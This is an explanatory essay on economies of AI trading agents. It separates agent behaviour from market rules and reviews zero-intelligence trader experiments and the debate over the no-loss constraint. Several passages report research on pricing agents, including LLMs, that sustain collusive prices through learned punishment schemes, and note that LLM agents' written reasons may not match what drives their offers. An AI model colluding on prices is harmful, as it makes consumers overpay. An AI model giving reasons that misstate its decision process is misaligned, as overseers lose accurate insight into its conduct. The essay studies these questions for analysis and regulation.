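# Agent Intent or Market Rules: Explaining Outcomes in Economies of AI Agents

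## Agents, market rules and the outcomes they produce together

An economy of AI agents is a market in which programs decide what to bid, ask or charge. Some are learning algorithms, which adjust their prices by trial and error over many thousands of rounds. Others are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, which read a description of the market and reply with an offer. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the term "LLM-agent market" for a market in which these agents negotiate and agree on the terms of exchange for their users. Researchers now run small markets of this kind in the laboratory, and the resulting prices are sometimes close to the textbook prediction and sometimes well above it.

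A high price can have different causes. The sellers may be greedy, each holding out for more than it needs. They may form a cartel, in which nobody undercuts because the others would retaliate. Or the market rules may push the price up regardless of who is trading. The list of completed trades can look the same in all three cases, but the remedy is to retrain the agents in the first, break up the cartel in the second, and rewrite the rules in the third.

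### Environment, institution and behaviour

The usual way to separate these causes comes from the economist Vernon Smith, who received the Nobel Prize in 2002 for his work on laboratory markets. Smith (2002), in *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, divides a market into an environment, an institution and behaviour. The environment is the fixed facts of who takes part, what a unit is worth to each buyer and what it costs each seller. The institution is the rules on who may offer what and when, who sees each offer, and how offers become binding trades. Behaviour is the offers agents choose to make, given the other two. Smith (2007), in *Economics in the Laboratory*, adds that the experimenter controls the environment and the institution, and observes the behaviour.

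Agent *i* sends a message *m*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ, *I*), where *e*ᵢ is its own value or cost, *I* is the rules and *b*ᵢ is its way of behaving. The outcome is *I*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ), the trades and prices that the rules produce from everyone's messages. The rules both turn messages into trades and give agents a reason to send different messages. So if a researcher changes the rules and the price moves, the rules caused the change, but they may have done so through the agents' behaviour.

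### A market small enough to work by hand

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) built a market with four buyers and four sellers, each of whom can trade one unit per period. The units are worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers and cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. Matching the highest value with the lowest cost and working down gives the largest possible gains from trade.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain from the trade |
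|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 50 | 85 | −35 |

Only the first three trades are worth making, so the efficient number of trades is three and the maximum gain is 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Prices do not affect this sum, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays.

A competitive equilibrium price is one at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. Every price from 65 to 70 qualifies, because three buyers are willing to buy and three sellers are willing to sell. At 60, the seller with a cost of 65 drops out, leaving three buyers for two units. At 80, the buyer with a value of 70 drops out, leaving three sellers for two buyers.

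Allocative efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the possible 120. It can be high when prices are far from the competitive band and low when the average price is inside it. If only the two best trades take place, both at 80, the price is far above the band, but the traders realise 115 of the 120, or 96%. If the buyers and sellers instead pair off as 100 with 85, 90 with 65, 70 with 45, and 50 with 30, and each pair splits the difference, all eight traders make a profit. The four prices (92.5, 77.5, 57.5 and 40) average about 67, inside the competitive band. The gains are only 15 + 25 + 25 + 20 = 85, or 71%, because the buyer at 50 and the seller at 85, who should have stayed out, took the places of better partners.

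Bad pairing of this sort also happens among human traders. In the 1940s Edward Chamberlin gave his Harvard students cards with values and costs, let them walk around the room to find trading partners, and wrote each price on the blackboard. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) reports that the students made more trades than competitive theory predicts in 39 of 46 sessions and never made fewer, and that prices varied widely. Chamberlin concluded that competitive theory was a poor guide to markets whose traders do not know the equilibrium. Vernon Smith, who had taken part as a student, later kept the cards but had buyers and sellers call out their offers to the whole room, and he repeated the market over several trading "days" with the same values and costs. Prices and quantities were so close to the competitive prediction that he at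 first thought the result was an accident.

Smith had changed both the trading rules and the traders' chance to learn from earlier days, so comparing his results with Chamberlin's does not show how much each contributed. In an experiment published in 1964, he varied only whether sellers, buyers or both could make offers. Prices favoured the side that could not make offers. The shift was statistically significant but not large, and the one-sided markets were as efficient as the two-sided ones.

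### Three sets of trading rules

In a continuous double auction, buyers can post bids and sellers can post asks at any time. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) specifies the rules exactly. The market keeps one standing bid, the highest so far, and one standing ask, the lowest so far. A new bid at or below the standing bid has no effect. A bid between the two becomes the new standing bid, and a bid that reaches the standing ask produces a trade immediately at the ask price. If a seller with a cost of 45 has the standing ask at 80 and a buyer with a value of 90 bids 80, they trade at 80, although any price between 45 and 90 would have benefited both.

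A call market collects sealed bids and asks before matching them. In Chupilkin's version, the program pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask, and sets the price at a rounded midpoint. Because the program does the pairing, traders need to do little to find the right partners themselves. If all eight traders stated their true values and costs, the midpoints of the three matched pairs would be 65, 67.5 and 67.5, all inside the competitive band.

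In a posted-offer market, each seller names one take-it-or-leave-it price, and the buyers then choose sellers simultaneously. If three buyers pick the same low-priced seller, one gets the unit and the other two may buy nothing, while other sellers sell nothing. Trades can therefore fail even if every price is reasonable.

Two markets can both be double auctions and still have different rules. Struski and colleagues let a round of their double auction run for up to 300 turns, so an agent can revise its offer many times and recover from a cautious opening bid. In Chupilkin's double auction, each agent arrives once per period, in random order, and must accept, post or pass, so it can't recover from a cautious bid by revising it.

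The line between market rules and agent behaviour is not always sharp. Chupilkin instructed buyers in their prompts not to bid above their value, and his program also lowered any such bid to that value. Struski and colleagues let their agents trade at a loss. Whether a ban on losses counts as a market rule or as part of the trader's behaviour matters a good deal for the experiments with traders that bid at random.

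### Prices among a few firms

The competitive band is a sensible benchmark for the four-buyer market. Smith notes that three or four buyers and as many sellers are enough for competitive results in a wide range of environments, even when each trader knows only its own value or cost. Most research on algorithmic pricing instead studies two firms that post prices to many consumers. The competitive band is a poor benchmark in that setting, and researchers usually use the Nash price, at which neither firm could earn more this period by changing only its own price.

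The Nash price normally lies above cost, and collusion has nothing to do with it. Take two firms with a cost of 1 per unit whose products are similar but not identical. A firm that charges 1 earns nothing. If it charges 1.10 it loses some customers to its rival, but not all of them, and earns 0.10 on each one who stays. It pays to go on raising the price until the profit on lost customers cancels the extra margin on the rest. With sales *q*, price *p* and cost *c*, that point is where

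*p* − *c* = *q* / |d*q*/d*p*|.

The right-hand side is the firm's sales divided by the rate at which a price rise drives customers away. It shrinks towards zero only if customers leave over the slightest price difference, as they might for identical goods on a comparison website. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests language-model agents in a two-firm game where the Nash markup is 0.47, giving a price of 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price, about 1.92.

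Researchers often report where a price falls between these two points, using an index that is 0 at Nash and 1 at monopoly. A price of 1.70 scores about a half. A price of 1.47 would look like a 47% overcharge if measured against cost, but it scores 0 on the index. Calling a price supracompetitive therefore means little unless the writer says which benchmark it exceeds. The word "competitive" does not identify the benchmark either. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) calls prices at or near Nash "competitive prices", and Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, applies "competitive" to whatever price would prevail without coordination, even if it exceeds cost because each firm has some market power. Neither is the price at which supply meets demand in the four-buyer market.

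### What "intent" can mean for an AI agent

People who ask whether an agent meant to raise prices may be asking about its objective, its policy, or the reasons it writes down.

The objective is what the designer told or trained the agent to pursue. In Tran and Yu's trading prompt, the goal is to maximise total profit over all periods, with no mention of competition, collusion or punishment. For a learning algorithm, the objective is a reward formula, including the weight placed on future profit. An agent rewarded only for the current period has no incentive to consider what a rival will do in the next one. Smith paid his human subjects in cash so that their goals would match the numbers on their cards. An experimenter using a language model relies on a sentence in a prompt, which the model may not follow.

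Agents' objectives explain less about market outcomes than one might expect. Economic theory assumes that traders seek profit at the competitive equilibrium, at the Nash price and inside a cartel, so profit-seeking alone cannot explain why these outcomes differ.

The policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it sees into offers, and it corresponds to behaviour in Smith's scheme. It also covers situations that never came up, so two agents may charge the same price for a hundred periods and still differ in what they would have done had a rival cut its price. Harrington sees an opening for regulators because a human manager's pricing strategy is hard to know, while an artificial agent's is written down in its algorithm. This is true of an algorithm whose strategy is a table listing a price for every situation, but much less so of a language model, whose rule is spread over a vast number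 of numerical weights that nobody can read as a pricing strategy. Tran and Yu instead force one agent to cut its price and record how the other responds.

The written reasons are the explanations an agent produces along with its offers. Chupilkin prompts agents for a line of reasoning with every bid, and Tran and Yu's agents keep notes from one period to the next. This text is some evidence, but it is also model output and may not describe what drives the offers. In Tran and Yu's experiments, most of the agents that wrote about price wars never engaged in one.

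### High prices and collusion

Suppose again that the four-buyer market produces two trades at 80, and the seller with a cost of 65 sells nothing. Why didn't that seller ask 79, when it could have taken a customer from another seller and earned 14?

Perhaps the rules forbade the seller to cut its price. Harrington's example of a high price without collusion is a government price floor, which firms might lobby for. Or perhaps the seller was stubborn or confused, and followed a fixed rule such as "never ask less than 80" that cost it money. Or perhaps it expected the others to answer a cut today with lower prices tomorrow, leaving it worse off. Only this last case is collusion as Harrington defines it, with firms using "strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme" that rewards a firm for keeping to the high price and punishes it for departing from that price.

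The threat of punishment has to be large enough to deter cheating. Tran and Yu analyse a market in which two traders know an asset's value and earn more jointly if both hold back their orders. If each trader earns 64 per period at the Nash outcome, their formulas give 72 to a trader in the cartel and 81 to one that cheats while its partner still holds back. Cheating therefore gains 9 at once, but if the partner responds by returning to Nash play for good, it costs 8 in every later period. For a trader that values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, the later losses total 8δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 9 when δ is above 9/17, or about 0.53. If the partner would not respond at all, cheating pays at every δ. In that case, two traders who go on earning 72 are each passing up a higher profit, and something other than a cartel has to explain why they hold back.

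Some researchers object that this definition is too narrow. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for supracompetitive prices of any origin, and cites an argument by Ibrahim Abada and his co-authors that these prices hurt consumers whatever policy produced them. That argument is right about harm, since a buyer who pays 80 is equally badly off whether or not anyone enforced the price. But the narrower definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a ban on retaliation would do nothing about sellers who never retaliate.

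High prices without enforcement are also more than a theoretical possibility. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes a model in which two short-sighted firms have no way to collude, yet prices still climb to collusive levels. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that learning algorithms can lock in high prices without punishment, so a test for punishment would miss them. A negative result rules out a cartel, or at least the kind of retaliation the test could detect, but the high price remains. Struski and colleagues add that high prices among language-model traders are hard to attribute to collusion because the agents do not reliably reach the competitive price in the first place.

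The same program can produce both kinds of high price. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) ran one type of learning algorithm many times in a two-firm market with the same costs, demand and rules each time. In 36% of the simulations, the algorithms learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Some of the other simulations also had high prices, even though the algorithms had not learned such punishments.

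## How random traders reach efficient outcomes

LiCalzi and Pellizzari (2007), in *Simple market protocols for efficient risk sharing*, point out that standard experiments with people cannot separate the effect of market rules from the traders' response to them. One way to avoid this problem is to use traders that have no goals and cannot adapt. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, filled a double auction with programs that bid at random. As long as the programs never traded at a loss, they realised almost all the possible gains from trade.

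### Two ideas from 1962

The experiment combined two results that economists published in 1962. One was Vernon Smith's finding that human double auctions come close to competitive equilibrium. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) describes Smith's first session, in which eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit. Competitive theory predicted six trades at $2.00. The opening period produced five trades, all below $2.00, with the first at $1.70 and the second at $1.80. Over the next four periods, prices and quantities moved steadily closer to the prediction.

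The other result came from Gary Becker, who asked what happens if consumers choose at random among the things they can afford. Suppose a consumer with $100 spends a random part of it on bread, with every amount equally likely. At $2 a loaf, the consumer buys 25 loaves on average. At $4 a loaf, the average falls to 12.5. Demand falls as the price rises, even though the consumer ignores the price. But Becker's model had no trading rules. Sunder explains in *The importance of structural rationality* that Becker assumed an imaginary auctioneer who finds the equilibrium price before anyone trades. Gode and Sunder put Becker's random choosers into Smith's double auction.

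Gode and Sunder discovered almost by accident that random traders can reach efficient outcomes. After the stock market crash of 1987, the press blamed trading programs. Sunder doubted this and set up a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students first traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with the way the students had traded, but prices still settled in the predicted range of $82 to $86. When the students asked their teachers to enter a program, Gode and Sunder wrote a single line of code that picked a random price without risking a loss. A market with twelve copies of it reached an efficiency of around 99%, about the same as the students had achieved by hand. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for errors in their software and found many, but correcting them did not change the result.

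### The 1993 experiment

Gode and Sunder ran five markets, each with a different schedule of values and costs, and filled each with three kinds of traders in turn. According to Ladley's *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012), there were twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers. The human traders were graduate business students. A trading period lasted four minutes for people and 30 seconds for programs.

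The market was a continuous double auction. Each trade took place at the price of the earlier offer and canceled all remaining offers. Buyers with several units to trade had to buy the most valuable first, and sellers had to sell the lowest-cost first.

An unconstrained zero-intelligence trader, or ZI-U, drew each offer at random from the whole range of prices up to 200. A ZI-U buyer with a value of 90 could bid 150 and lose 60 on the trade. A constrained trader, or ZI-C, drew only from prices that could not cause a loss. A ZI-C buyer drew from zero up to its value, and a ZI-C seller drew from its cost up to 200. Neither kind of trader remembered or learned from earlier trades, or took other traders' offers into account. Duffy reports the following averages.

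| Traders | How they chose prices | Average allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ZI-U | At random, losses possible | 78.3% |
| ZI-C | At random, no losses | 98.7% |
| People | As they liked | 97.6% |

Stopping the random traders from making losses raised efficiency by about 20 percentage points, and then replacing them with people who wanted to earn money lowered it by about one point. Gode and Sunder concluded that human motives and cognitive abilities had an effect of "second-order magnitude at best".

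The efficiency of ZI-U traders, which ignore their own values, depends heavily on the supply and demand schedules, so a figure such as 78% means little without them. Consider the market from the previous section, with buyers' values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 and sellers' costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. If ZI-U traders have enough time, all eight will trade, because any bid can eventually meet any ask. The values add up to 310 and the costs to 225, so the total gain is 85 out of a possible 120, or 71%, regardless of who trades with whom. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, calculated the efficiency if every unit traded under two other schedules and got 88% and 56%. Ladley puts the efficiency of ZI-U traders in the 1993 markets at about 90%, well above Duffy's average.

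Prices also differed between the three kinds of traders. In one market with an equilibrium price of 80, ZI-U prices jumped around throughout. ZI-C prices varied widely early in each period and then converged towards 80, while human prices stayed close to 80.

### How gains from trade go missing

Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, examined which market rules make random trading efficient. They identified three causes of inefficiency: traders make trades that lose money, traders fail to make profitable trades, and traders who would not trade in the efficient outcome displace those who would. ZI-C traders avoid loss-making trades by construction. The other two causes depend on the trading rules.

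Missed trades become rare if traders can keep trying. Take one buyer with a value of 1 and one seller with a cost of 0, who both draw their offers uniformly between 0 and 1. The bid is as likely to be above the ask as below it, so they trade with probability 1/2. The gain is 1 at any price, which makes expected efficiency 50% too. If they draw again each time they fail, the probability of a trade within *n* independent rounds is

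1 − (1/2)ⁿ.

The probability that the pair has traded is 75% after two rounds, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. Trade happens faster in a double auction that keeps the best offers standing. After two offers each, the pair has failed to trade only if both bids were below both asks, which is one of six equally likely ways to order them, so the probability of a trade is 83% instead of 75%. Repeated offers can make up for a lack of skill only if the rules allow them, and Chupilkin's double auction does not.

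Random bidding also tends to bring the best partners together early. Suppose a ZI-C buyer has value *v*, a ZI-C seller has cost *c* below *v*, and asks can go up to *M*. The probability that a single bid and a single ask cross is

(*v* − *c*)² / [2*v*(*M* − *c*)].

The formula squares the gain from trade, *v* − *c*, so pairs with a large gain are much more likely to trade. When *M* is 200, the buyer with a value of 100 and the seller with a cost of 30 trade in about 14% of attempts. The buyer with a value of 70 and the seller with a cost of 65 trade in only about one attempt in 750. If the market closes before that last pair trades, the lost gain is only 5.

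The same process narrows the range of prices, without any trader needing to know the equilibrium price or aim for it. At the start, a trade in the four-buyer market can happen at any price between 30 and 100. Once the buyer at 100 has traded with the seller at 30, and the buyer at 90 with the seller at 45, only the buyer at 70 and the seller at 65 can still trade without a loss, and their price must lie between 65 and 70. Tubaro (2009) uses this mechanism in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* to explain why the last price in a period is likely to be near equilibrium.

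### When the wrong traders trade

A market can be inefficient even when no trader makes a loss, as the bad pairings in the previous section showed. In an example from Tubaro, five trades are all profitable but realise only 33% of the possible gains.

A single high-cost seller can also reduce the total gains. Suppose in the four-buyer market the seller with a cost of 85 sells to the buyer at 100, the seller at 30 sells to the buyer at 90, and the seller at 45 sells to the buyer at 70. The gains are 15 + 60 + 25 = 100, which is 20 less than the maximum of 120. The loss arises because the seller at 85 has displaced the seller at 65, and it equals the difference between their costs. All three trades are profitable, and later trades cannot recover the loss because the only traders left are a buyer at 50 and a seller at 65.

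Resale would solve this problem, because the seller at 85 could buy a unit from the seller at 65 and deliver that one. Gode and Sunder ruled out resale in their markets because it is often impractical for services and perishable goods, and because it would bring every market to 100% efficiency given enough time. Asset markets allow resale, and nearly random traders can even produce price bubbles in them.

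Economists call the seller at 85 and the buyer at 50 extra-marginal, since neither would trade in competitive equilibrium. Gode and Sunder analysed how much such traders can reduce efficiency, using a model with one worthwhile trade, between a buyer with value 1 and a seller with cost 0, and an unlimited number of extra-marginal traders. The calculation is easiest with extra buyers only. Each values the unit at β, which is less than 1, so efficiency falls by 1 − β if one of them gets it. Because their number is unlimited, the highest of their random bids is practically equal to β.

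Suppose first that the buyers submit sealed bids and the highest bid wins. The right buyer loses whenever its random bid is below β, which happens with probability β. Expected efficiency is therefore 1 − β(1 − β), which reaches its minimum of 75% at β = 1/2.

In a double auction the seller also makes an offer. In Gode and Sunder's version, everyone submits an offer before the market compares the highest bid with the lowest ask, and unsuccessful offers remain in place for the next round. An extra buyer gets the unit in a given round only if the right buyer's bid and the seller's ask are both below β, which has probability β². If the bid is below β and the ask is above it, nobody trades and both draw again. If the right buyer bids more than β, no extra buyer can outbid it, and it will get the unit sooner or later. The overall probability of displacement, *D*, must therefore satisfy

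*D* = β² + β(1 − β)*D*, so that *D* = β² / (1 − β + β²).

Expected efficiency is 1 − (1 − β)*D*. Its lowest value is 81%, when β is about 0.64. Sunder reports this minimum for the double auction.

| Extra buyers' value (β) | Displacement, sealed bids | Efficiency, sealed bids | Displacement, double auction | Efficiency, double auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 84% | 5% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 33% | 83% |
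| 0.64 | 64% | 77% | 53% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 91% | 89% | 91% |

Efficiency never falls very far because extra buyers who value the unit very little seldom win it, and those who often win it value it almost as much as the highest-value buyer does. The rules that higher bids take priority and that traders must honour their offers produce this effect without any trader having to reason about it. If the seller instead had to accept whoever bid first, one of the *n* extra buyers would get the unit with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), and efficiency could fall almost to zero.

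The 81% minimum applies to a market that collects everyone's offers before matching them. The 1993 experiment used a continuous double auction, in which an extra-marginal buyer can get a unit by bidding before a better buyer does. Niu and Parsons (2018) likewise write in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* that a call market trades only the most competitive offers, whereas a continuous double auction lets extra-marginal traders make deals. The requirement to trade their best units first probably helped Gode and Sunder's traders somewhat. When each trader holds several units, this requirement keeps most extra-marginal units out of the market early in the period. Duffy considers it important to the 1993 result and points out that it is not a rule of the double auction.

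### A price ceiling that no trader responds to

Random traders can also show whether a change in prices requires a change in strategy. Suppose a regulator sets a maximum price slightly above the competitive equilibrium. In standard theory this should have no effect, because the equilibrium price is still legal. The economist F. M. Scherer predicted in 1970 that it would help sellers collude by giving them an obvious price to hold out for. Laboratory markets with human traders contradicted both predictions, since prices started lower than they did without a ceiling. The experimenters suspected that buyers were responding strategically, lowering their bids because the ceiling forced sellers to open with lower asks.

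Gode and Sunder repeated the experiment with ZI-C traders. Without a price ceiling, the average price equaled the equilibrium price of 46.5. When they had the market reject every bid and ask above 47, the average fell to 45.01. The traders still drew their offers from the same ranges, so the average fell only because the ceiling removed high offers and left low ones in place.

The random traders reproduced five of the seven effects that experimenters had seen in human markets. They did not reproduce the brief rise in prices above the old price ceiling after experimenters removed it, because that requires memory, which ZI-C traders lack. They also could not reproduce differences in bargaining ability between buyers and sellers that persisted after a ceiling was introduced, because the random traders are identical.

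The match means that lower prices under a ceiling are not by themselves evidence of strategy, but it does not prove that human prices fell for the same mechanical reason. People also learned to ignore the ceiling, which had no effect once a human market had settled at equilibrium. Random traders do not learn, so every period was like the first for them.

### Interpreting the comparison

The 1993 experiment gives a lower bound on what double-auction rules and a ban on losses can achieve together when nobody seeks a profit. In its five markets, that bound was about 99% of the possible gains. Because ZI-U and ZI-C traders used the same double auction, the 20-point difference between them shows the effect of the ban. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the rules. Gode and Sunder attributed efficiency largely to the structure of the auction, but they counted the ban as part of that structure,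 whereas critics regard it as a feature of the traders' behaviour. The later model is better evidence for the trading rules because its traders always avoid losses. Minimum efficiency in that model rises from zero to 75% with binding offers and price priority, and to 81% when sellers can make offers too.

Agents with goals can do worse than random traders, and people scored slightly below ZI-C traders on average. Niu and Parsons observe that when traders are too greedy, their bids and asks never meet, so no trade takes place. A language model that trades only at a large profit could therefore realise less of the gains from trade than a program that bids at random. If language-model agents reach 95% efficiency in a double auction, that is not evidence of skilful trading unless random traders do clearly worse in the same market.

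Similar efficiency scores do not mean that people trade at random. Gode and Sunder said that their programs were "not intended as descriptive models of individual behavior", and human traders do much better than random ones in some markets. Duffy cites an experiment by Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox in which sellers paid a large cost if they traded, so they had to guess how many others would trade. People were much less efficient there than in an ordinary double auction, but random traders were significantly worse than people.

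Efficiency also doesn't measure how traders divide the gains, since it does not depend on the price. In their work on price ceilings, Gode and Sunder noted that raising the highest price a random seller may ask pushes prices up slightly, with a negligible effect on efficiency. The experimenter sets that limit and so partly determines how the gains are split between random buyers and sellers. In the 1993 markets, human traders' profits moved slightly closer to their equilibrium levels from one trading day to the next, while random traders' profits showed no such trend.

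Prices are much less stable with random traders than with people. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in ZI-C simulations and 1.70 in human markets. ZI-C prices do narrow during a period, but they scatter again when the next period starts with a full set of values and costs. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that this narrowing should not count as convergence, which in human markets lasts from one period to the next.

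Even the average ZI-C price can miss the equilibrium. Duffy reports simulations by Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten, who tried four shapes of supply and demand and found that ZI-C prices approached equilibrium in only one. In that market, random trades were equally likely to fall above or below the equilibrium price. In the other three, the equilibrium price was at the edge of the range of possible prices, so the average could not settle there. Paul Brewer and his co-authors removed the narrowing by giving traders a new unit after every trade. ZI-C prices then showed no tendency towards any equilibrium, while prices among human traders in the same market still converged.

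## Does the no-loss constraint belong to the market or to the trader?

Gode and Sunder's random traders became about 20 percentage points more efficient once they could no longer trade at a loss. Gode and Sunder called the ban "market discipline", reasoning that the market had to forbid loss-making trades because traders who made losses could not settle their accounts. On this reading, a market rule produced the efficiency and the traders contributed nothing. Gjerstad and Shachat argue instead that the ban restricts how traders behave. If they are right, the 1993 experiment compared two kinds of trader in the same market.

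The view that the no-loss constraint belongs to the market is still common. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the ban on loss-making trades as a "budget constraint" and attributes most of the result to market structure. It adds that rules matter even more when the traders are software with unknown objectives.

### Why an exchange could not enforce the ban

Suppose a buyer brings an amount of money *M* to the market. Gjerstad and Shachat accept that an exchange has good reason to reject a bid *b* above *M*, because the buyer could not pay. This limit, *b* ≤ *M*, is a true budget constraint. But it does not stop a buyer with 150 in cash from bidding 120 for a unit that is worth 90 to it. To prevent that bid, the exchange would also have to ensure that the buyer brings no more money than the unit's value *v*. The ZI-C rule therefore needs both conditions,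 *b* ≤ *M* ≤ *v*.

No real exchange would impose the condition *M* ≤ *v*, because an exchange does not know what the unit is worth to the buyer and has no reason to limit the buyer's money. Gjerstad and Shachat write that enforcement would require interrogating buyers about their values, searching them for extra cash and confiscating it. Even then, a buyer could evade the rule by lying about its value.

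The settlement argument also has a problem with sellers. *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments* (Gjerstad and Shachat, 2002) points out that a seller who already owns the unit can deliver it at any price. If its cost is 65 and it sells at 40, it has made a bad deal but can still settle. This objection assumes that the cost is what the seller gives up by parting with the unit. A seller that had to pay 65 to produce the unit, and had no other money, could not settle at 40.

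A budget also fails to produce the ZI-C rule when buyers want several units. A buyer that values its first unit at 90 and its second at 60 might have a budget of 150. If only the budget limited its bids, the buyer could pay 140 for the first unit and lose 50.

Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban is a condition of individual rationality, a term from game theory for refusing any trade that would leave one worse off. A buyer that starts with *M* and pays *b* for a unit worth *v* ends up with *M* − *b* + *v*. This is at least as much as it started with if

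*M* − *b* + *v* ≥ *M*, or *b* ≤ *v*.

The buyer's money cancels out, so the ZI-C rule depends only on what the unit is worth to the buyer.

### How much rationality the ban requires

Tubaro agrees that the ban on losses is not a budget constraint, and notes that only an authority that knew everyone's values could enforce it. Gode and Sunder could do this because they had assigned the values themselves. She contrasts this with an auction experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin that had a real settlement rule. The experimenters gave each bidder a starting balance, allowed bids above value, and excluded anyone whose balance fell to zero.

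But Tubaro thinks Gjerstad and Shachat make the random traders look too rational. To translate the market into standard economic theory, they derive each buyer's demand by assuming that the buyer maximises utility, whereas a ZI-C buyer with a value of 90 is as likely to bid 9 as 89. Tubaro is right about the traders, but the budget interpretation still fails, because the inequality above does not assume that anyone maximises anything. Her point does count against the statement in Gjerstad and Shachat's 2002 paper that ZI-C traders "do in fact seek profits", because these traders avoid losses but do not try to make larger profits.

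Sunder has since defended the 1993 result on different grounds, writing that the no-loss conditions are "so weak as to be almost indistinguishable" from the settlement rules that markets impose. The two do sometimes coincide. For example, a dealer with no money of its own, who must repay a loan from the sale of the unit, cannot pay more than the unit is worth. But Sunder also calls the no-loss conditions "individual rationality conditions" and says that he and Gode assume traders "have the judgment to avoid losses", which largely concedes that the conditions belong to the trader. He can still argue that they require very little of a trader. That is true, but a small requirement on traders can still have a large effect on the market.

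A record of trades is not enough to answer this question. Suppose a ZI-U buyer with a value of 90 trades on an exchange that rejects any bid above 90, and the buyer immediately draws a new random bid after each rejection. Its valid bids are spread evenly between 0 and 90, like those of a ZI-C buyer. The two buyers would behave differently only if the exchange's rules changed. Without the ban, the ZI-C buyer would still avoid losses, but the ZI-U buyer would not.

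### What the ban does for efficiency

A trade can add to the total gains even when one trader loses on it. If a buyer who values a unit at 100 pays 110 to a seller whose cost is 30, the buyer loses 10 and the seller gains 80, for a total gain of 70. Total gains fall when a unit costs the seller more than it is worth to the buyer, as when a seller with a cost of 85 trades with a buyer who values the unit at 50. At any price, at least one of them makes a loss, so a ban on losses prevents the trade.

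Individual rationality is not always necessary or sufficient for an efficient outcome, although Gjerstad and Shachat claim it is "both necessary and sufficient". If four buyers each value a unit at 100 and four sellers each have a cost of 30, ZI-U traders with enough time will realise all the gains, even though some of them lose money. Gains can also go unrealised when nobody makes a loss, as in the earlier example where eight traders paired off badly and realised only 71% of them.

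The claim that individual rationality is sufficient rests on a theorem published in 1975 by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter. They showed that traders who keep proposing random trades, but never one that would leave them worse off, eventually reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. But the theorem assumes a trading procedure called the B-process, which does not limit the quantity in a trade. In their 2002 paper, Gjerstad and Shachat give an example of a seller and a buyer who could both gain from trading two units but not from trading one. Random traders who avoid losses would find the two-unit trade in the B-process, but they would never trade in an auction that handles one unit at a time. Gjerstad and Shachat also acknowledge that a ban on resale can prevent an efficient outcome.

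Random traders also depend on being able to keep drawing new offers. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops this assumption and finds that avoiding losses is then no longer enough for efficiency in a continuous double auction. The double auction still does better than the other sequential trading rules it compares, with or without new draws. Learning raises efficiency sharply when traders cannot draw again and lowers it slightly when they can.

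The same question applies to the requirement that traders with several units trade the best ones first. Tubaro regards this as a sensible way for a trader to behave, and illustrates it with an example from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit, in which a household buys water for its essential needs before it buys water for a fountain. However, the 1993 result did not depend on this requirement, since Tubaro notes that Gode and Sunder also reported efficient outcomes when each trader had only one unit.

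The 1993 result still holds as a claim about traders and rules together. Traders who do no more than avoid losses can realise nearly all the gains from trade if the rules give priority to the best offers and let traders keep trying. But the 20-point difference between ZI-U and ZI-C traders comes from the traders' behaviour.

### Stable prices require learning

Gode and Sunder also claimed that ZI-C prices converge to equilibrium. High efficiency is not evidence of convergence, and ZI-C prices vary about five times as much within a period as human prices. Gjerstad and Shachat show that a simple learning program is enough to close this gap. The median standard deviation of its prices was 1.74, compared with 1.70 for people and 8.53 for ZI-C traders. Sellers in the program use past bids, asks and trades to estimate how likely buyers are to accept each possible ask, then choose the ask with the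 highest expected profit. Buyers choose their bids the same way. The figure for people excludes the first five periods of each session, when they were still learning, but extra practice would not have helped ZI-C traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat ask whether anyone would say prices on a grain exchange had converged if they behaved like ZI-C prices. The first three buyers of the day might pay $624, $371 and $736 for a contract, and the last might pay $514, close to the equilibrium price. Prices would be just as erratic the next day.

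In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) traced the errors in average ZI-C prices to asymmetric supply and demand, and showed that probability theory predicts the size of those errors. For example, if four sellers each have a cost of 50 and three buyers have values of 100, 90 and 70, the equilibrium price is 50, because at any higher price all four sellers want to sell and at most three buyers want to buy. ZI-C sellers never ask less than 50, so the average price is above equilibrium.

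This market is still fully efficient, because all three buyers eventually trade and it makes no difference which sellers they trade with. Hanifan, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Time Matters*, describe Cliff's result as showing that random traders do not reach human levels of "market efficiency" in asymmetric markets. Cliff and Bruten's own summary is about prices, and the example shows why prices and efficiency should be treated separately.

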